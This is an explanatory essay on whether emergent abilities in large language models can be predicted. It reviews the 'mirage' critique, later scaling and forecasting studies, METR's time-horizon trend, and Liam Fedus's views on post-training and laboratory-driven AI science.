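Some readers took the mirage critique as evidence against fears of sudden, unpredictable AI abilities. An open letter signed by more than 1,000 technology leaders had recently warned of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) reported in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023) that this concern could perhaps be set aside, and quoted Schaeffer as saying that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". The AI researcher Andrew Ng used the critique in *Why Science-Fiction Scenarios of AI's Emergent Behavior Are Likely to Remain Fictional* (2024) to argue that harmful abilities such as deception will grow gradually, leaving plenty of time to spot them. According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an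 explainer from CSET, a Georgetown University policy centre, the US House Science Committee wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the emergence paper.

These readings conflate whether a change is sharp, whether anyone can predict it, and whether it matters in use. Water freezes abruptly but predictably, since its freezing point is known. A gradual change can surprise people if nobody is measuring it. An ability can matter a great deal whether it appears suddenly or gradually.

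The critique's account of sharpness is convincing for arithmetic and weaker for multiple-choice tests. Its case on predictability is much less complete. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that the results of existing models followed smooth curves, and CSET notes that researchers devised the smoother metrics only after seeing the jumps. Wei agrees that a smooth surrogate metric would be very significant if people could use it to predict the abrupt one, but in 2023 he had seen no substantial evidence that any could do this for exact match or multiple choice. Hu and colleagues soon provided such evidence for exact answers, using small models.

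The critics mostly do not dispute the practical importance of the 2022 claim. A model that can almost carry out a cyberattack may pose little danger, while one that can complete it poses a lot, even if token edit distance had been falling for years.

The critique does help safety researchers who suspect that a dangerous ability is coming. They can measure its component steps, use larger tests and let smaller models make thousands of attempts. Ng's optimism depends on this kind of work, since he assumes people will keep testing and monitoring their systems. But someone first has to think of the ability and find a way to measure it. CSET gives the example of a RAND Corporation experiment on whether language models help people plan biological attacks. The participants spent hundreds of hours devising and scoring plans to test models that already existed. CSET thinks it would not be straightforward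 to find an easy, continuous measure for predicting the scale at which a future model would make a difference.

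## 2024 to 2026: attempts to forecast capabilities, and Fedus's later views

In 2023 Jason Wei asked for a smooth surrogate metric that could predict when a score would rise abruptly. Researchers have since built several, and some work well on benchmarks where models already score above chance. Predicting when an ability will first appear is still much harder, partly because two models of the same size, trained on the same data, can differ in whether they have it.

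### First attempts, in 2024

Hu and colleagues' method of repeated attempts does not work on multiple-choice tests. Rylan Schaeffer, the first author of the mirage critique, took up the problem of predicting scores on these tests with a larger group in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). They traced much of the difficulty to the wrong options. Even a forecaster who knows exactly how probable the right option will be can't work out the score, because it also depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong ones. If a model gives the right option a probability of 30%, it answers incorrectly when the three wrong ones get 35%, 20% and 15%, but correctly when they get 25%, 25% and 20%.

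Du and colleagues tried to predict abilities from the pretraining loss instead of the model's size. According to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, Du's team trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On MMLU and the math word problems in GSM8K, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain value, and then rose. The loss predicted the score largely regardless of model size, and the jumps remained when the team used smoother metrics such as the Brier score.

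Forecasters can predict loss well, so this helps them, but only after some model has crossed the threshold and its location is known. The threshold may also move if the training data changes. The survey describes a later experiment in which two models had the same perplexity but very different abilities.

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell and colleagues, 2024) connects Fedus's two 2022 papers. The emergence paper had located jumps in performance by testing models without further training, while the instruction-finetuning paper had shown that further training gives small models abilities they seemed to lack. Snell's team finetuned small models on the task they wanted to forecast, which made the jump appear at a smaller scale. They measured how far the jump moved and used this to estimate the scale at which it would occur without finetuning. In *Random Scaling of Emergent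 Capabilities* (2025), Zhao, Qin and colleagues take the result to suggest that small models may have the capacity for such a task but see too few examples of it in pretraining. The method requires a forecaster to have already thought of the task and collected training examples for it.

### Forecasting the score itself

A simpler approach is to fit a curve directly to the scores. At Apple, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, did this with models of up to 17 billion parameters and twelve popular benchmarks. Their formula is

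*−ln Q = A/C^α*

where *Q* is accuracy, adjusted so that guessing counts as zero, *C* is training compute, and *A* and *α* are numbers fitted separately for each benchmark. It has the same form as the law that Hu and colleagues had used for model size.

The formula is smooth, but it can produce a curve that looks like emergence. Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves *−ln Q*. A model that starts at about 0.2% would then rise to 4%, 20%, 45%, 67% and 82%. The first increase would be too small to detect on a small test, and the next two would look like a jump.

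The team fitted the curves to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and used them to predict runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points, and the largest was 5.6, on GSM8K. Earlier methods first predicted a loss or probability and then converted it into a score, which the Apple researchers argue compounds the errors of both steps.

But when they fitted the curves, they left out every run that scored less than five points above chance, because those scores were too noisy. This is statistically sensible, but it removes the part of the curve that the 2022 dispute was about, and a developer whose models all still score at chance would have no data to fit. The largest runs also used only about 4 × 10²² FLOPs, around a sixtieth of what Google used to train PaLM in 2022.

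The twelve benchmarks may also be unusually predictable. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite an earlier study by Lourie in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. In their own experiments, they trained models with as few as 4 million parameters and varied the hyperparameters, settings such as the learning rate that a developer chooses before training. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law even for the loss. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models were much more sensitive to these settings than large ones, so an irregular trend among small models may only reflect poor tuning. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolation compounds small errors even when the models are well tuned.

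In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of progress in models that still fail. They measured how well each model predicted each token of an expert's written solution. A model that could never produce the crucial step on its own may still assign that step a high probability given the text before it. The researchers calculated 80 such measures, including how often the expert's next token was among the model's top five predictions.

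They used these measures to rank 18 reasoning models on difficult benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. On benchmarks they had not used to choose the measures, the rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. The correlation was only 0.36 when the models were ranked by loss on ordinary web text.

They also used the first 80,000 training steps of OLMo-3-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, to predict its scores at 1.4 million steps. Their average error across ten multiple-choice benchmarks was 2.4 points, compared with 5.9 for a forecast from the loss and 5.5 for one from compute. Their error was 0.1 points on MMLU but 6.9 on OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, where the forecast from compute was almost exact.

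This is close to the surrogate Wei asked for, but it predicts how one model will perform after more training, and a larger model might not follow the same curve. On the hard reasoning benchmarks, Patel and colleagues extrapolated only the surrogate and did not forecast accuracy. The best measure also differed between tasks, so a forecaster has to choose one before knowing which will work. Periodic Labs is among the affiliations on the paper, but Fedus is not an author.

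### Same size, different outcome

These forecasts assume that a model's scale, data and training method determine its score. Zhao and colleagues tested this by training the same model many times and changing only the random seed, a number that sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data.

In one experiment, they trained 200 small transformers at each size to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into a group that could do the longer sums and a group that mostly failed, with few in between. As size increased, the share of successful models rose fairly gradually, but the most common score jumped.

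Suppose 20% of training runs succeed at one model size, 50% at the next and 80% at the third. A laboratory that trains one model at each size might see two failures and then a success, and report that the ability emerges at the third size. Another laboratory, using different random seeds, might report that it emerges at the first. Since developers usually train only one model at each large size, chance could explain some of the thresholds reported in 2022, though nobody can now tell which ones.

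The two groups remained when the researchers replaced exact match with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer. The metric therefore did not cause the split, which counts against the view that smoother metrics always remove the jump. Models with a single layer never learned to handle longer sums, however wide they were, so there was also a real minimum size. But that minimum was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

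Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so for MMLU the team reset the last attention layer and the output layer of Qwen2.5-0.5B, an already trained model with half a billion parameters. They then trained 80 copies on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, some copies scored nearly zero and the rest scored 25% or more. A version with 1.5 billion parameters scored at roughly the level of guessing or better every time.

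The failing copies scored zero on a four-option test, which is worse than guessing, because they had not learned to reply with one of the options. The experiment is therefore better evidence about learning the format than about knowledge. It is unknown whether the largest models split in the same way.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked inside models for the cause of emergent abilities. They used Pythia, a family of open models with copies saved throughout training. They studied five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models per size, each trained from a different random seed. One task was to continue a sequence of numbers that had started to repeat. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned it, but some of the smaller models never did. Larger models learned it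 earlier on average, though the timing varied between seeds.

In the run the researchers examined closely, the probability of the right token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). The model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on, changed at the same time. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers copied up to 16 of the later checkpoint's patterns into the earlier one, which then recovered most of the later one's performance. So the earlier checkpoint already had most of what it needed, but had not learned which tokens to attend to.

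These are elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and the explanation doesn't yet give a forecast. To predict when an ability will appear this way, someone would have to know which attention patterns it needs and how hard they are to learn. In artificial tasks where the researchers controlled the right pattern, the difficulty of learning it depended heavily on the length of the input. At the longest length they tried, models made no progress in 10,000 steps, although the rule was the same as in the short version.

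### Why a smooth average doesn't date an ability

Many sudden gains can add up to a smooth curve. If a model learns 1,000 skills, each abruptly and at a different time, the total rises steadily. A forecaster may correctly predict that the model will learn about 50 more in the next stage of training without knowing which 50. Baherwani and colleagues favor an explanation of this kind for why loss falls smoothly while particular skills arrive abruptly.

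OpenAI saw the same contrast with GPT-4. Krajewski and colleagues recount that the company forecast GPT-4's average performance on a set of programming problems from models trained with up to a thousand times less compute. Results on individual problems could still get worse before improving as compute increased.

The best-known average comes from METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025, when the best public model had a horizon of about an hour, METR estimated that horizons were doubling about every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it reported that horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months.

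A trend like this is very useful for planning for more capable systems in general. But a model with a ten-hour horizon fails about half the tasks of that length, and the trend doesn't identify which half. The model might be unable to do an important two-hour task, or already able to do a dangerous one that takes a week. The trend also measures progress over calendar time, so it combines the effects of larger training runs with those of better data, post-training and tools. It is closer to Steinhardt's forecasts of the MMLU record than to the 2022 question of what a model of a given scale can do.

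### The post-training behind a forecast

By the end of 2022, the smallest model known to benefit from instruction finetuning was about 850 times smaller than a year earlier. It therefore makes little sense to say that models below a certain size "can't" do something without saying how they were trained after pretraining. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci describe an analysis of several thousand public models by Sun and Wang (2025), who found significant differences in scores between pretrained and post-trained models, but not between models with ordinary finetuning, instruction finetuning and reinforcement learning. This result is an average over very mixed models, so the choice of method may still matter for a particular ability.

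Krajewski and colleagues found that a model's chance of solving a programming problem at least once in *k* tries also follows a predictable curve, and that extra tries help more when the model was trained with more compute. A success rate measured with one try is therefore different from an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in a thousand tries.

For a safety evaluation, this means stating what post-training the model had, which prompts and tools it could use, and how many attempts it got. If the developer plans to train the model further, or to release its parameters so that others can, a test of the current version gives only a lower bound on what people may soon get out of it. Forecasts should include the same details. Patel and colleagues followed their surrogate through the post-training of one OLMo model and extrapolated it over nearly a doubling of that training. But the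 training recipe stayed the same, and a forecaster can't assume that the curve will hold under a new one.

### What Fedus has said since

In interviews in 2025 and 2026, Fedus mentioned forecasting mostly in passing. Several of the remarks come from his appearance on the podcast The Frontier, which the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus：数学之后，AI该去实验室了* (2026). The article summarizes and translates his remarks, so it is a better guide to his opinions than to his exact words.

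Fedus thinks ChatGPT could not have succeeded with technology at the level of GPT-3. In his account, the newer base model, GPT-3.5, had learned far more of the patterns in internet text, which gave finetuning and reinforcement learning more to build on. This bears on forecasting because it implies that pretraining limits what post-training can achieve. However, he is talking about a product's success, and he gives no threshold.

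The reward used in post-training also affects a model's capabilities. In Midha, Fedus and Cubuk's *Building an AI Physicist* (2025), an interview by the investor Anjney Midha that The Cognitive Revolution rebroadcast, Fedus said that early versions of ChatGPT were weak at mathematics because their reward function encoded being a friendly assistant and did not measure whether an answer was correct, as later reward functions did. A forecast of these models' mathematical ability based on pretraining alone would have missed this effect.

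In his most relevant remark, reported by 机器之心, Fedus described establishing predictable scaling from user feedback as an important achievement of his team at OpenAI. If so, at least one part of post-training had something like a scaling law. But this is also his least detailed remark. The report doesn't give the curve, what it predicted or how far it held, so outsiders can't compare it with the published work.

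He also recalled that when colleagues guessed how many users ChatGPT would attract, most said 10,000 or 50,000 and the boldest said a million. They were forecasting demand rather than capabilities. GPT-3.5 had been available to programmers for months, and the team was surprised by how many people wanted to use it once they could simply talk to it.

Another anecdote is about a question on quantum mechanics that Fedus kept as a private test. Every model answered it badly until reasoning models arrived, and he was struck by how they corrected their own mistakes. This resembles an emergent ability, but it is weak evidence about the effect of scale because the change coincided with a new way of training models to reason. There was also only one question, and nobody seems to have measured whether earlier models were getting closer.

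Since leaving OpenAI, Fedus has mainly argued that progress in physical science needs experimental data. Midha asked him and his co-founder Cubuk why ever larger models wouldn't eventually master physics anyway. Fedus replied that scaling laws still seem to hold, but that they describe performance on a particular distribution of data, usually text from the internet. Other distributions, he said, scale differently. He thinks a model that becomes superb at coding might help a cancer researcher with analysis but would not go on to cure cancer, because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

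Cubuk added that performance on unfamiliar tasks may also improve as a power law, but with a slope so shallow that reaching the goal could take centuries. This claim about forecasting is reasonable and fits the finding, cited by Lourie and colleagues, that pretraining loss is a reliable guide to capabilities as long as the pretraining data stays the same.

Fedus made a related point on No Priors' *AI for Atoms* (2026), where he called it a fallacy to treat intelligence as a scalar, a single number. He said a system can be world class in one area of mathematics and do much worse when someone slightly alters the questions. If he is right, even an accurate forecast of average ability could mislead people about a similar task.

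The two founders give several reasons why published papers can't supply the data they need. An engineer at Periodic found that reported values for one material property spanned many orders of magnitude. A model trained on those values could learn to reproduce the spread without getting any closer to the true figure. Scientists also rarely publish failed experiments, which a model could learn from. The founders also argue that science requires acting on a result and trying again.

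Periodic is therefore building laboratories in which robots and people mix powders, heat them and measure the resulting materials. Language models read the literature, direct the experiments and use smaller networks designed for atomic systems. The results guide the next round of experiments and serve as the reward in training. Fedus told No Priors that the models of 2022 were far too weak for this, and that it became possible only once models reasoned better and used tools more reliably.

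Fedus has a commercial interest in the argument that AI needs laboratories like his, and the early evidence for it comes from Periodic itself. The company released its first model, Periodic Neon, in September 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters, and Periodic post-trained it on data from its own laboratory to interpret X-ray diffraction patterns, which show how atoms are arranged in a material. According to 机器之心, the company says Neon beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. So far, only Periodic has reported this result.
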